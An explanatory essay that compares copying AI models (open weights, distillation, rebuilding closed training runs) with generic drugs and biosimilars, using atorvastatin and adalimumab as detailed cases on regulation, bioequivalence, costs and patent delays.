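# Generic Drugs, Biosimilars and the Copying of AI Models

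## Two ways to copy a medicine, and the comparison with AI models

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine whose chemical structure chemists can write down exactly. A biosimilar is a copy of a medicine that living cells produce, and whose structure nobody can determine completely. Both reach the market after the original and usually sell for less, but a biosimilar takes far more time and money to make. According to *Why are biosimilars much more complex than generics?* (Pagani, 2019), a generic takes about two years and one to two million dollars, while a biosimilar takes five to nine years and more than $100 million. The biosimilar figures are an industry estimate from Pfizer, which sells biosimilars, but the gap would remain wide even if they were considerably wrong.

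Companies copy AI models too. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Others keep theirs secret, and rivals try to build something as good. A few writers have begun to call the cheap downloadable models generic drugs, and perhaps rebuilding a secret model is like making a biosimilar. If these comparisons hold, they could help predict how fast a new AI capability will spread beyond the company that first had it.

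### Small molecules and biologics

Aspirin is a small-molecule drug. Chemists synthesize it, and they can write down and check its exact structure. One molecule has 21 atoms and weighs 180 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). A typical monoclonal antibody, a protein that binds to one chosen target in the body, has about 20,000 atoms and weighs 150,000 daltons. *Small molecule versus biological drugs* (GaBI Online, 2012) gives these figures and the difference that matters most for copying, which is that an antibody's structure depends on the manufacturing process and aspirin's does not.

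Antibodies are biologics, which are drugs made by living cells. Biologics are usually large proteins, and their molecules vary slightly from one another. The antibody adalimumab, an arthritis drug that most patients know as Humira, consists of 1,330 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and is produced by engineered mammalian cells, according to its US label, *Humira PI* (2005). The order of the amino acids is the same in every molecule, but the sugars that the cells attach to the protein vary, even within one batch. Pagani adds that the proteins clump into aggregates of different sizes and that traces of the cells and their growth medium remain.

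Manufacturers manage this by controlling the process tightly. They grow every batch from a master cell bank, a frozen stock of engineered cells. They also track quality attributes, which are measurable properties such as the attached sugars, and keep each one within a set range. People in the field say that "the process is the product", but an outside company has no access to the cell bank and has to engineer its own cells. *What do oncologists need to know about biosimilar products?* points out that when a biologic's patent expires, the public has the protein's sequence and structure but no precise production information.

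Regulators call the original drug, against which they compare a copy, the reference product. A generic has the same active ingredient as a small-molecule reference product. Its maker runs inexpensive chemical tests of identity and purity, then one clinical trial of bioequivalence, which tests statistically whether the two products deliver the same drug to the bloodstream at nearly the same rate and to nearly the same extent. If they do, regulators infer that the generic will work for everything the original works for, and they approve it without requiring its maker to repeat the efficacy trials, which saves most of the money.

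That inference is harder to draw for a biologic. A biosimilar is a copy that its maker has shown to be highly similar to the reference product, with no clinically meaningful differences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its *Overview of Biosimilar Products* that the mix of protein variants is never exactly the same from one batch of the original to the next, so a copier has to show that its own variation resembles the original's. The comparison includes laboratory measurements, tests of function, and trials in people. Regulators choose some of these requirements and can change them. In October 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that narrows the conditions under which it asks for a comparative efficacy trial, as the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) has reported.

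### Weights, training runs and recipes

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they make up the finished model. A large language model has billions of them, stored in a file like any other data. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights.

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights from data. A language model's weights start out more or less random. The model predicts the next fragment of many texts, and the training code adjusts the weights after each batch to improve later predictions slightly. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The recipe for a run consists of the data, the code, the settings and the order of the steps. Nobody can simply read this recipe off the finished weights, much as nobody can read a cell-culture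 protocol off a vial of antibody.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes openness as a spectrum on which a developer may share weights with limited documentation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that developers cannot recall weights once people have them. A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, and users send questions in and get answers back. The law firm Steptoe counts weights, training datasets and training protocols among an AI developer's "crown jewels", and it describes the choice between patenting such things and keeping them as trade secrets. A patent requires its owner to publish the invention, while a trade secret lasts for as long as it is kept secret.

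Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Lee, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, describe it as a transfer of knowledge from a teacher model to a student model. The copier needs only the teacher's answers, which it can buy. The closest parallel in medicine is perhaps the biosimilar maker that buys vials of the original drug to measure them. But the biosimilar maker uses its measurements as a target, while the student model learns directly from the teacher's answers.

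### The claim and its two halves

The claim is that released weights are like a small molecule, fully specified and cheap to copy, and that reproducing a frontier training run is like copying a biologic, because the process is hidden and shapes the result. A frontier training run is one that produces a model among the most capable of its day.

If anything, the comparison between open models and generic drugs understates how easy the copying is. A generic manufacturer still has to work out a synthesis, press a tablet and test it in volunteers, whereas a copied file is identical to the original. The comparison between closed models and biologics has a weakness, because a closed model's weights are just as fully specified as an open model's. Someone who stole the file could make a thousand more copies, but someone who stole a crate of antibody would have only what was in the crate. The comparison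 therefore describes the position of an outsider who sees the model's answers but lacks the file, not the model itself.

The generic half of the comparison comes from the investor Tomasz Tunguz, who wrote in March 2026 that AI was having its "generic drug moment". In *Would You Buy Generic AI?*, Tunguz (2026) wrote that the ibuprofen Costco sells under its Kirkland label is the same molecule as the branded Advil and costs 80% less, and that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for 90% less. Tunguz has a stake in the matter because he founded the venture capital firm Theory Ventures and, by his own account in *About Tomasz Tunguz*, invests there in AI-first software startups, which tend to gain when models get cheaper.

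Tunguz supports his claim that V3 matches GPT-5.2 by citing DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, which came out about a year before GPT-5.2 and so cannot have tested it. The comparison with generic drugs is also inexact, because DeepSeek trained V3 itself, for $6 million by Tunguz's figure, and V3 does not share GPT-5.2's weights. Two models can do the same job without one being a copy of the other, just as aspirin and ibuprofen both relieve headaches but are different drugs.

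A better example of a generic appears further down the same post. The hosting companies Together AI and DeepInfra run DeepSeek's published model on their own machines and sell access to it. Tunguz gives their prices as $1.25 and $0.21 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against $0.14 from DeepSeek. These companies offer the same model as DeepSeek, just as a generic drug contains the same molecule as the original, but they charge more than DeepSeek does, whereas generics usually cost less than the original. One likely reason is that DeepSeek was not charging a monopolist's price, so the other companies had little room to undercut it.

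Brantley (2026), in *Who's Afraid Of Open Source?*, made the same comparison that July using the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and added that in AI "nobody waited for the patent to expire". Brantley's main example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, has the same flaw as Tunguz's. By Brantley's own account, Moonshot spent years and hundreds of millions of dollars on K3, which is expensive for a generic. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Martian, use generics in *Position* to argue for a law requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models, with 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters (another word for weights). They cite the Hatch-Waxman Act, the US statute behind today's generics, which they say makes companies disclose formulas and trial results so that others can copy their drugs. Their proposal would let developers keep their optimizers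 and the details of their training data secret. Disclosing the product is enough to copy a small-molecule drug, but if the second half of the claim is right, it would not be enough to reproduce the full model.

Nobody appears to have compared closed models with biologics in print, so that half of the analogy is only a hypothesis. The closest published remark is in the newsletter Interconnects, which predicts that frontier developers will sell an "extremely hard to replicate technology". It compares them to Apple on that point, and compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Microsoft in how they sell subscriptions.

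A more general doubt applies to both halves of the comparison. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports on a workshop where participants repeatedly compared AI to drugs, warns that drugs typically have stable, well-defined compositions, while AI systems change over time and behave differently in different settings. The warning is about evaluating AI in clinics, and it applies more strongly to closed models, which their owners can update at any time, than to a downloaded file, which stays the same.

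### Why a forecaster would want a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new one will go. Someone planning a kitchen renovation can add up the estimated time for each step or ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The second method is often more accurate because the neighbours' totals include delays nobody planned for.

Forecasters of AI diffusion, the spread of capabilities from their first developer to others, have little data to work from, because large language models are recent and companies often don't disclose how they made theirs. Yet governments need an estimate of how long diffusion will take. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill, they have until a downloadable model gains it to prepare, because a downloadable model can't be taken back. Medicine has decades of records on copying. By Pagani's figures, the two kinds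 of drug copy differ at least fiftyfold in cost and roughly two- to fivefold in time, so a forecaster's choice between them matters. The number of years doesn't carry over directly, because AI developers don't have to run trials in patients before releasing a copy. But the pattern might, including which obstacles slow copiers down and how many copiers get past them.

A comparison with medicine also has to separate two delays. The legal wait is the time during which patents or exclusivity rights forbid a copy. The development time is how long a copier needs to make and prove a copy once allowed to do so. The two can differ greatly. Adalimumab's core protection ended in 2016, but many secondary patents held off broad US entry until 2023, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026). Those seven years don't measure how hard the antibody is to make. Tunguz mixes up the two delays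 when he writes that the generic window opens after two decades in medicine and within weeks in AI. The two decades are the patent term, so his weeks should be compared with the roughly two years that a generic takes to develop.

For AI models, the lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lead of the best closed models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it at only a few months. These figures can't be compared directly with the five to nine years it takes to develop a biosimilar, because a lag doesn't measure development time. A rival may have begun its own training run long before the closed model appeared, in which case the lag is shorter than the time its development took. In a July 2026 post, Tunguz observed that open models have repeatedly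 caught up with closed ones without materially pulling ahead.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions fit a pill, an antibody and a language model, and the answers make the cases comparable.

1. **What does the copier start with?** A generic maker has the full structure, and a biosimilar maker has a sequence and some purchased vials. An AI developer may hold the weights themselves, a published recipe, a paper that leaves out half the recipe, or only a closed model's answers.

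2. **What must the copier rebuild?** For a biologic this means a cell line and a production process. For AI it ranges from nothing at all to the data, the code and the whole training run.

3. **How does the copier show sameness?** Two copies of a weight file are either identical or not, and a computer can check in minutes. Two separately trained models need benchmarks, and no rule comparable to bioequivalence lets anyone infer from equal scores that they will do equally well at everything else. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) floats a requirement of this kind for companies that modify someone else's model, who would show that it still meets the original's safety benchmarks, as a generic maker shows equivalence. Proof of sameness is worth a lot in medicine. Nearly every US state requires or permits pharmacists to substitute a generic, and generics typically take most of the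 market very quickly, as Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, note. Buyers of AI can switch without proof of sameness, so a rival model only has to be good enough for the job.

4. **What do the copy's time and money come to?** The clock should start when the copier is free to begin, which leaves out the legal wait. Costs need the same care, since a quoted sum may cover only the final training run and omit the salaries and the failed attempts.

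5. **How many copiers succeed?** Counting approvals alone can mislead. By the end of 2024 the FDA had approved 63 biosimilars of 18 reference products, but 13 of the 63 had not yet gone on sale, according to Eastern Research Group's *U.S. Biosimilar Market Entry Challenges and Facilitating Factors* (2025), a study for the US health department. Eight of the 18 originals had only one or two biosimilars, and four had six or more. The companies that gave up early are harder to count, in medicine and in AI alike, and leaving them out makes copying look easier than it is.

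## Atorvastatin, a pill whose molecule is fully known

Atorvastatin, which Pfizer sells as Lipitor, lowers cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the liver uses to make it. It brought in over $13 billion in its best year and was the best-selling drug in history, according to Pharmafile's *Watson launches first generic Lipitor in US* (2011). Generic versions went on sale in the United States on 30 November 2011. Few drugs have given other companies a stronger financial reason to copy them, so atorvastatin is about as favourable a case for fast copying as medicine has.

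### How the copies arrived

A legal settlement, not chemistry, set the date. Ranbaxy, an Indian generics company, was the first to challenge Lipitor's patents. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, Pfizer settled by licensing Ranbaxy to sell atorvastatin in the US from that day. Ranbaxy also kept its right to 180 days as the exclusive generic seller, which US law gives the first challenger as a reward.

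Ranbaxy nearly missed its launch of generic atorvastatin because it was in trouble with regulators over two of its Indian factories. The FDA approved only tablets from its New Jersey plant. GaBI Online's *Ranbaxy gets FDA approval and launches generic atorvastatin* cites a Bloomberg report that the approval may also have depended on a rival, Teva, supplying the active ingredient. If so, Teva made the molecule and Ranbaxy made the tablets, and neither needed anything from Pfizer's factories.

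Pfizer had meanwhile arranged an authorized generic, which is the brand company's own product under a different label. Pfizer made the tablets, Watson Pharmaceuticals distributed them, and Pfizer took 70% of the net sales. Watson began shipping before Ranbaxy. The FDA announced Ranbaxy's approval more than 14 hours after Watson's announcement, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic Lipitor Era Dawns With Watson's Launch, Followed By Ranbaxy's Last-minute Approval*.

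Lipitor prescriptions fell by about half, from 724,799 in the week ending 11 November to 359,235 in the week ending 9 December (Medical Xpress, 2011). In that December week pharmacies also filled nearly 476,000 new prescriptions for generic atorvastatin, but just under 80% of those were for Watson's version, which came from Pfizer. That week is therefore poor evidence of how fast rivals can copy a drug.

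Ranbaxy did better over the following months. Aitken, Berndt and colleagues (2013), in *The Regulation of Prescription Drug Competition and Market Responses*, tracked US pharmacy sales of six drugs that lost their protection between 2009 and 2013. During the 180-day generic exclusivity period for Lipitor, Ranbaxy had about 35% of atorvastatin prescriptions, Watson just under 25% and the brand about 40%. That is a lot for a brand to keep; Cozaar and Lexapro, also in the study, kept about 15%. Industry analysts attributed the difference to large rebates for insurers and coupons that cut patients' copayments to $4.

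The price dropped a little when the generics arrived, stayed nearly flat until the 180 days ran out, and then fell sharply. Lipitor had six competitors by the seventh month and seven by the twelfth. By May 2013 commercial insurers and their patients were paying pharmacies roughly $1.50 a day for atorvastatin, judging by the ratios that Aitken and colleagues give. That is about $45 a month, compared with the $115 to $160 that the Associated Press (2012) reported as Lipitor's original price. The $45 is an average across brand and generic sales and includes the pharmacy's margin, so the generic makers were probably getting much less.

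Using a national survey, Lin, Baumann and colleagues (2021) found in *Trends in Use and Expenditures for Brand-name Statins* that private insurers' annual spending on brand-name atorvastatin fell from $4.72 billion to $0.13 billion two years after exclusivity ended. Between 2012 and 2014, the number of adults taking any form of atorvastatin rose from 12.5 million to 15.0 million, while the number taking the brand fell from 3.9 million to 0.7 million, according to survey data summarized by NEJM Journal Watch.

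### Why nobody needed Pfizer's factory

An atorvastatin molecule has 76 atoms, and anyone can look in the patents or on the drug's label to see how they are joined. But two of the carbon atoms can each have their neighbours in either of two spatial arrangements, so four different molecules fit the same flat diagram, and only one of them is the drug.

A copier can check that it has the right one with ordinary laboratory instruments. Nuclear magnetic resonance shows which atoms are next to each other, mass spectrometry measures the molecule's mass, and chromatography separates the four arrangements from one another and from impurities. If all the results match, the copier has made atorvastatin. Pfizer's route may be cheaper or cleaner than a rival's, but both produce the same molecule. Sertkaya, Lord and Berger (2021), in *Cost of Generic Drug Development and Approval*, describe this step as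 "a generally simple structural characterization" for most small molecules.

Copying the tablet takes more work than copying the molecule. US labels name the inactive ingredients, such as binders and coatings, but usually not the amounts. A generic company buys the brand's tablets, takes them apart, and tries formulations until one dissolves as it should and stays stable. The Hatch-Waxman Act lets generic companies rely on the original company's clinical trials, but Upadhyay and colleagues are not quite right that it also makes drug companies disclose their formulas. Sertkaya and colleagues treat full disclosure of ingredients as a policy that could still make copying cheaper, and estimate that it could save $3.35 million per eye or ear drug.

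### The route through the Hatch-Waxman Act

Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy generally had to run its own animal studies and clinical trials, even though the brand company had already shown that the drug worked. The Hatch-Waxman Act, passed that year, created an abbreviated application for generics and, in exchange, gave brand companies some new protections.

1. **Waiting to apply.** After the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it accepts no generic application for five years, or four if the applicant challenges a patent. Lipitor won approval in late 1996, so this protection ended in late 2001. Patents account for the other ten years.

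2. **Building the application.** The Act lets a copier develop and test its product while the brand's patents are still in force. The copier has to show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route into the body as the original, with nearly the same label. It also has to show that the product is bioequivalent and stable, and that its factory meets manufacturing standards.

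3. **Answering the patents.** The brand company lists its patents in an FDA register known as the Orange Book. The copier then states that there are none, that they have expired, that it will wait for them to expire, or that they are invalid or don't cover its product. Lawyers call that last statement a Paragraph IV certification.

4. **Going to court.** The brand company has 45 days to sue after it receives notice of a Paragraph IV certification. If it sues, the FDA generally holds back final approval for 30 months while the case proceeds.

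5. **The 180 days.** The first company to file a patent challenge gets six months in which the FDA generally approves no other challenger. An authorized generic escapes the rule, because the seller uses the brand's own approval. That is how Watson could compete with Ranbaxy from the first day.

6. **Approval.** The FDA rates the generic as therapeutically equivalent to the brand, and pharmacists can then substitute it. Only about 20% of applications pass on the first review. The rest go back to the applicant with a list of deficiencies.

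A copy can therefore be ready years before it goes on sale. Teriflunomide, a multiple sclerosis drug, is an extreme example. The FDA approved the first generics in 2018, but patients could not buy one until March 2023. Tavasoli Hozouri, Conrad and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Cost Savings from New Generic Drug Approvals in 2023*, found that the price then fell from $305 to $36 a tablet.

### What "bioequivalent" means in numbers

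In a typical bioequivalence study, each volunteer takes the brand and the copy at separate times, far enough apart for the first dose to clear the body. Half take the brand first and half take the copy first. Technicians draw blood repeatedly after each dose and plot the concentration of the drug over time. They then measure each curve's highest point, which reflects how fast the drug enters the blood, and the area under the curve, which reflects how much enters in total.

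The statistician then divides the copy's average by the brand's for both measurements. The copy passes if the entire 90% confidence interval for each ratio, not only the ratio itself, lies between 80% and 125%. Separate, tighter limits apply to the amount of drug in the tablet, so this range doesn't mean that a generic may contain 20% less drug than the brand or 25% more, as people sometimes think.

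The limits of 0.80 and 1.25 are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, since their natural logarithms are −0.223 and +0.223. If a copy delivers 80% as much drug as the brand, the brand delivers 125% as much as the copy, so the test gives the same result whichever product is the numerator.

The statistician calculates the interval on a logarithmic scale, adding a margin on each side of the average. For the usual two-period study, the margin is t × s × √(2/n), where n is the number of volunteers, s measures how much one person's exposure varies from dose to dose, and t comes from a standard statistical table.

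Suppose that 24 volunteers take both products, a person's exposure typically varies by about 20% between doses (so s is 0.198), and the copy delivers 95% of the brand's exposure on average. For 24 volunteers, t is 1.717 and the margin is 0.098. The logarithm of 0.95 is −0.051, so the interval runs from −0.149 to 0.047. Converted back to percentages, the interval is 86% to 105%, so the copy passes.

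If the copy delivers 88% on average and everything else stays the same, the interval runs from just under 80% to 97%, so the copy narrowly fails even though 88% is well inside the limits.

If the company repeated the study with 48 volunteers and the average again came out at 88%, the margin would shrink to 0.068 and the interval would run from 82% to 94%. The copy would pass and be approved, even though an interval that excludes 100% is good evidence that the copy delivers less drug than the brand. Bioequivalence has never required two products to be identical. Its threshold is a convention, based on a judgment about how much difference matters to patients.

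Real studies are about this size. In FDA data from 2003 to 2005, cited by Sertkaya and colleagues, studies averaged 31 to 55 volunteers, depending on how variable the drug was.

### What it costs to make a generic

Sertkaya and colleagues at Eastern Research Group studied generics for the US health department in 2021, and the group did a similar study of biosimilars for the department in 2025. For the generics study, they interviewed manufacturers, contractors and other industry experts, and divided development into stages, each with a cost, a duration and a chance of success. The simplest case is an ordinary tablet with no patents left, for which the FDA accepts laboratory tests in place of a human study.

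| Stage | Cost | Months | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the active ingredient | $1,000,000 | 5.5 | 90% |
| Developing the tablet | $350,000 | 21 | 90% |
| Laboratory comparison with the brand | $30,000 | 1 | 90% |
| Early stability tests | $100,000 | 1 | 95% |
| Making trial batches | $525,000 | 2 | 95% |
| Application and FDA review | $421,899 | 28.4 | 81% |
| Whole project | $2.4 million | 59 | 53% |

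Only about half of these projects reach the market, so each success has to pay for nearly one failure. The company also has money tied up for years that it could have invested elsewhere, at an assumed return of 8.82% a year. With both included, the expected cost of one approved generic is $5.3 million. (The study's text gives slightly higher totals, $2.6 million in cash and $6.5 million in all, which don't match its own table.)

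Most of the difference between the 59 months and the two years that Pagani gives for a generic comes from the FDA's review, which only the longer estimate includes. The review takes nearly half of the 59 months, and the development work before it takes about 30 months.

Atorvastatin dissolves poorly in water, so companies that copy it also need a human study. For a simple tablet, Sertkaya and colleagues assume 50 volunteers at $2,000 each, or only $100,000 in total. But they also assume that 35% of such studies fail. Given the other figures in the table, that failure rate lowers the chance of reaching the market from 53% to about 35% and raises the expected cost of everything the company did before the study by about half.

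Proving that a copy works like the original can be very expensive even when the molecule is simple. An inhaled drug acts in the lungs, so its level in the blood may not show whether it works. The copier may then have to compare the two products in patients. One such study, with more than 900 people, cost about $45 million, which is much closer to the $100 million or more that Pagani gives for a biosimilar than to the cost of a generic pill. Yet the inhaled drug's active ingredient may be as easy to identify as atorvastatin. Copying is therefore cheap only when the molecule is known and a cheap test can predict how the copy will perform.

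### Prices and the number of copiers

One generic lowers the price much less than several do. *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (Conrad and Lutter, 2019), an FDA analysis, covers 181 products that first faced generics between 2015 and 2017. Based on the average prices manufacturers received, the generic price was 39% below the brand's earlier price with one generic producer, 54% with two, 79% with four and over 95% with six or more. The reductions were somewhat smaller in pharmacies' invoices, at 31%, 44% and 73% for one, two and four producers, mainly because wholesalers mark generics up more than brands.

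In that sample, 61% of the monthly observations came from products with only one or two generic producers. The 95% discounts that people associate with generics occur with popular drugs that many companies want to make.

The health department's policy office, known as ASPE, found a weaker effect of competition. In Medicare data on drugs whose first generics arrived between 2007 and 2019, ASPE's *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025) put the price reduction at about 20% with three competitors and 70% to 80% with ten or more. Conrad and Lutter's table implies 68% with three producers. Part of the gap probably arises because ASPE compared each drug with itself as more sellers arrived, whereas the FDA analysis pooled different drugs, and drugs that attract many producers may also be cheaper to make. ASPE also used a different price measure, the amount Medicare's drug plans paid pharmacies.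 ASPE's approach seems the better guide for forecasting how one more copier will change a given product's price.

Generics lower the price of some drugs far more than others, according to the newest FDA figures. Tavasoli Hozouri and colleagues estimate that the 773 generics approved in 2023 saved $18.6 billion in the twelve months after approval. Lurasidone, a drug for schizophrenia and bipolar depression, accounts for $5.2 billion of that because its price fell from $43 to $0.80 a tablet. Lisdexamfetamine, a treatment for attention deficit disorder, had 13 generics approved that year, but its price fell only from $12 to $9.

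Sertkaya and colleagues cite research in which about 10% of brands with expired patents had no generic competitor and another 25% had only one. A generic company compares its expected cost with its expected earnings, and it often decides not to copy a drug with few patients. Atorvastatin was never at risk of going uncopied, because it had nearly three million prescriptions a month before its generics arrived.

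### Two copies that went wrong

Small-molecule drugs are not always copied perfectly. In at least two well-known cases, approved generics turned out to be different from the original.

Wellbutrin XL is an antidepressant that releases its active ingredient, bupropion, slowly over the day. In December 2006 the FDA approved Budeprion XL, a generic that Impax made and Teva sold. Impax had tested only the 150 mg tablet in volunteers, and the FDA assumed that the 300 mg tablet would behave the same way. The FDA approved five generics of Wellbutrin XL on that basis.

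Patients soon reported that the 300 mg generic did not work as well. *US says Teva antidepressant is ineffective* (Perrone, 2012) recounts that the FDA reviewed hundreds of complaints and concluded in 2008 that the two products were essentially the same. The agency still asked Impax and Teva to test the 300 mg tablet in patients who had complained. The companies started a study but abandoned it in 2011 because they could not recruit enough of these patients.

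By then the FDA had decided to pay for its own study, in 24 healthy volunteers. The results came in August 2012 and showed that Budeprion XL 300 mg did not release bupropion into the blood at the same rate or to the same extent as the brand. The companies stopped shipping it that autumn, almost six years after approval.

The FDA then asked the other four makers to test their own 300 mg tablets. Three passed and Watson's failed, according to the FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013). So two of the five approved copies were not equivalent to the original. The agency also changed its testing standards for the drug, according to Gaffney's *In Response to Bioequivalence Concerns, FDA Reissues Standards for Popular Antidepressant* (2013).

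The problem was how the tablets released the bupropion, not the bupropion itself. Release depends on the copier's own engineering, and brand companies often patent their release mechanisms, which pushes copiers towards different designs. Companies that host identical AI weights face a milder version of this problem, because each one writes or configures the software around the file. A cheap test would have caught the fault in Budeprion, but nobody had run it on the 300 mg tablet.

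In July 2018 European and US regulators announced recalls of tablets of the blood-pressure drug valsartan that contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The contaminated ingredient came from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer that supplied many tablet makers. Huahai had changed its synthesis in 2012 to increase the yield. The new route used the solvent dimethylformamide, and at the end of one step the chemists added sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent. Traces of the solvent broke down into dimethylamine, which reacted with the nitrite to form NDMA.

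The valsartan was the right molecule, and it passed the standard tests. Those tests cover the impurities that chemists expect from a given process, and neither the company nor the regulators had expected this one. The choice of synthetic route can therefore matter even when the drug molecule is the same, because each route leaves its own impurities and laboratories usually find only the ones they look for.

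The harm to any one patient was probably small. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people had taken the highest dose from the recalled batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes. But the contamination had gone unnoticed for about six years, and regulators later found related impurities in other blood-pressure drugs. They have since required manufacturers to check whether any step in their synthetic routes could produce such impurities.

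## Adalimumab, an antibody that outsiders had to re-create

Humira was at least as tempting to copy as Lipitor had been. Its US sales at invoice prices, before rebates, were $35.6 billion in 2023. The FDA approved Humira on December 31, 2002, and by the end of 2024 it had approved ten biosimilars from ten companies. None of those companies had access to the cells or the process that AbbVie uses to make Humira. Eastern Research Group's biosimilar study, which drew on interviews with 26 developers, patent lawyers, pharmacists and others, describes what such companies have to do and what it costs them.

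### Measuring the original and building new cells

A company copying an antibody starts by buying the original, sometimes 100 batches or more, because it has to learn how much the molecules vary as well as what they look like. Its chemists confirm the order of the amino acids, locate the bonds that hold the folded protein together, and measure its shape and its attached sugars. One manufacturing specialist told Eastern Research Group that the sugars are the most challenging part. The chemists then use these batches to work out a range for each quality attribute. The industry calls the full set of ranges the original's fingerprint, and the copy has to match it.

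Next the copier's biologists insert the gene for adalimumab into host cells and screen hundreds of cell lines. Some lines make too little protein, some mutate, and the rest make proteins that differ in their details. The copier grows the promising lines in tanks and adjusts the temperature, acidity and nutrients, usually bringing one attribute of the protein within range at a time. It also has to develop a way to remove cells, viruses and other impurities, and a liquid in which the protein does not clump or break down. The chemists keep measuring throughout, because an adjustment that fixes one attribute can disturb another.

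For a simple biologic, this stage takes about 23 months, costs $7.0 million and succeeds 75% of the time. For a highly complex one, it takes 41 months, costs $14.2 million and succeeds half the time. The consultancy McKinsey looked at more than 200 biosimilar projects and put the average chance of success at 53%. These costs are small for the drug industry, although $14.2 million is about six times what a company spends on the whole development of a generic tablet. The stage is hard because of the time it takes and the risk of failure.

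### Testing the copy in people

The first human studies of a biosimilar compare its blood levels with the original's, usually in healthy volunteers, as studies of generics do. Researchers also measure how quickly the body clears the drug and check whether the volunteers develop an immune reaction to it. These studies average about 155 people each, nearly three times as many as studies of even the most variable generics, and a typical biosimilar has two or three of them.

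The price of the original drug and the need to develop an injection device can both make this stage longer. A year of Humira cost $77,586 in the United States in 2021, so treating a hundred trial patients for a year would have cost a copier almost $8 million for the drug alone. Copiers therefore often buy the original abroad. The FDA has wanted proof that the foreign version behaves like the American one, and about two-thirds of biosimilar developers have provided that proof through a bridging study, typically by adding a third group of volunteers. For drugs that treat immune diseases, Eastern Research Group estimates that the blood-level stage takes 10 to 12 months if the copier doesn't have to develop a device, and 31 to 39 months if it does.

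Until recently, most copiers then ran a comparative efficacy trial, in which patients take either the copy or the original and doctors compare the results. Amgen's trial of its copy, Amjevita, followed 350 patients for a year, according to Healthcare Dive. The average efficacy programme for an immune-disease drug enrols 697 patients, lasts 28.5 months and costs $38.3 million. About 86% of programmes succeed.

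Humira treats rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis, Crohn's disease and several other conditions. Regulators may approve a biosimilar for the same uses after a trial in only one of them, because a protein that closely matches the original in laboratory tests should work the same way in each disease.

### The biosimilar law of 2010

None of this would have led to a US approval before 2010, when Congress created an approval route for biosimilars in the Biologics Price Competition and Innovation Act. Europe had created one in 2005 and approved its first biosimilar a year later. The FDA approved its first, a copy of Amgen's Neupogen, in March 2015.

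The Act does for biologics roughly what the Hatch-Waxman Act did for pills by letting a copier rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the original is safe and effective. But the FDA may not approve a biosimilar until 12 years after it approved the original, whereas new small-molecule drugs get five years free of generics. The Act also sets out a procedure, known as the patent dance, in which the two companies exchange information about patents and manufacturing over about 254 days, though the Supreme Court made it optional in 2017. A lawsuit doesn't delay the FDA's approval for 30 months as it does for a generic, so a biosimilar maker can win approval during a patent case and start selling at its own risk.

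Adalimumab's 12 years of exclusivity ended on 31 December 2014. Amgen was the first company to apply for approval of a copy, in November 2015, so exclusivity, unlike the patents, probably did not delay the copiers.

The Act also created a higher status, called interchangeable. To earn it, the copier has to show that its product can be expected to produce the same clinical result as the original in any given patient, and that alternating between the two is no riskier than staying on the original. A pharmacist can then substitute the product without asking the prescriber, as with a generic pill. Only the United States makes this distinction. The European Medicines Agency stated in 2022 that the biosimilars it approves are interchangeable with their originals, and left rules on substitution to national governments.

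At first the FDA expected copiers seeking interchangeable status to run a switching study, in which some patients alternate between the original and the copy. It relaxed that expectation case by case, and by June 2024 it had approved nine of 13 interchangeable products without such a study. The first interchangeable version of a biologic gets a period of exclusivity, during which the FDA can't give the same status to a rival. Boehringer Ingelheim won exclusivity for its adalimumab, Cyltezo, in 2021. It couldn't sell Cyltezo until July 2023 because of its settlement with AbbVie, and by then the exclusivity on two of the three strengths had run out.

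### What the patents cost in time

AbbVie obtained at least 132 patents on Humira from 247 applications, according to published counts. It sued Amgen over 61 patents in August 2016, seven weeks before the FDA approved Amgen's Amjevita, and they settled in September 2017. AbbVie later sued Boehringer Ingelheim, Sandoz and Alvotech, and all three settled. The other companies took licences, apparently without being sued. The deals let the copiers sell in Europe from 2018 but kept them out of the United States until 2023, and required them to pay AbbVie royalties.

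| Biosimilar | Company | FDA approval | US launch | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amjevita | Amgen | September 2016 | January 2023 | 6.4 |
| Cyltezo | Boehringer Ingelheim | August 2017 | July 2023 | 5.8 |
| Hyrimoz | Sandoz | October 2018 | July 2023 | 4.7 |
| Hadlima | Samsung Bioepis | July 2019 | July 2023 | 3.9 |
| Abrilada | Pfizer | November 2019 | November 2023 | 4.0 |
| Hulio | Mylan | July 2020 | July 2023 | 3.1 |
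| Yusimry | Coherus | December 2021 | July 2023 | 1.5 |
| Idacio | Fresenius Kabi | December 2022 | July 2023 | 0.5 |
| Yuflyma | Celltrion | May 2023 | July 2023 | 0.1 |
| Simlandi | Alvotech and Teva | February 2024 | May 2024 | 0.2 |

The dates come from Eastern Research Group, whose tables are inconsistent about Hyrimoz. One gives a launch at the end of September 2023, but another records sales from July.

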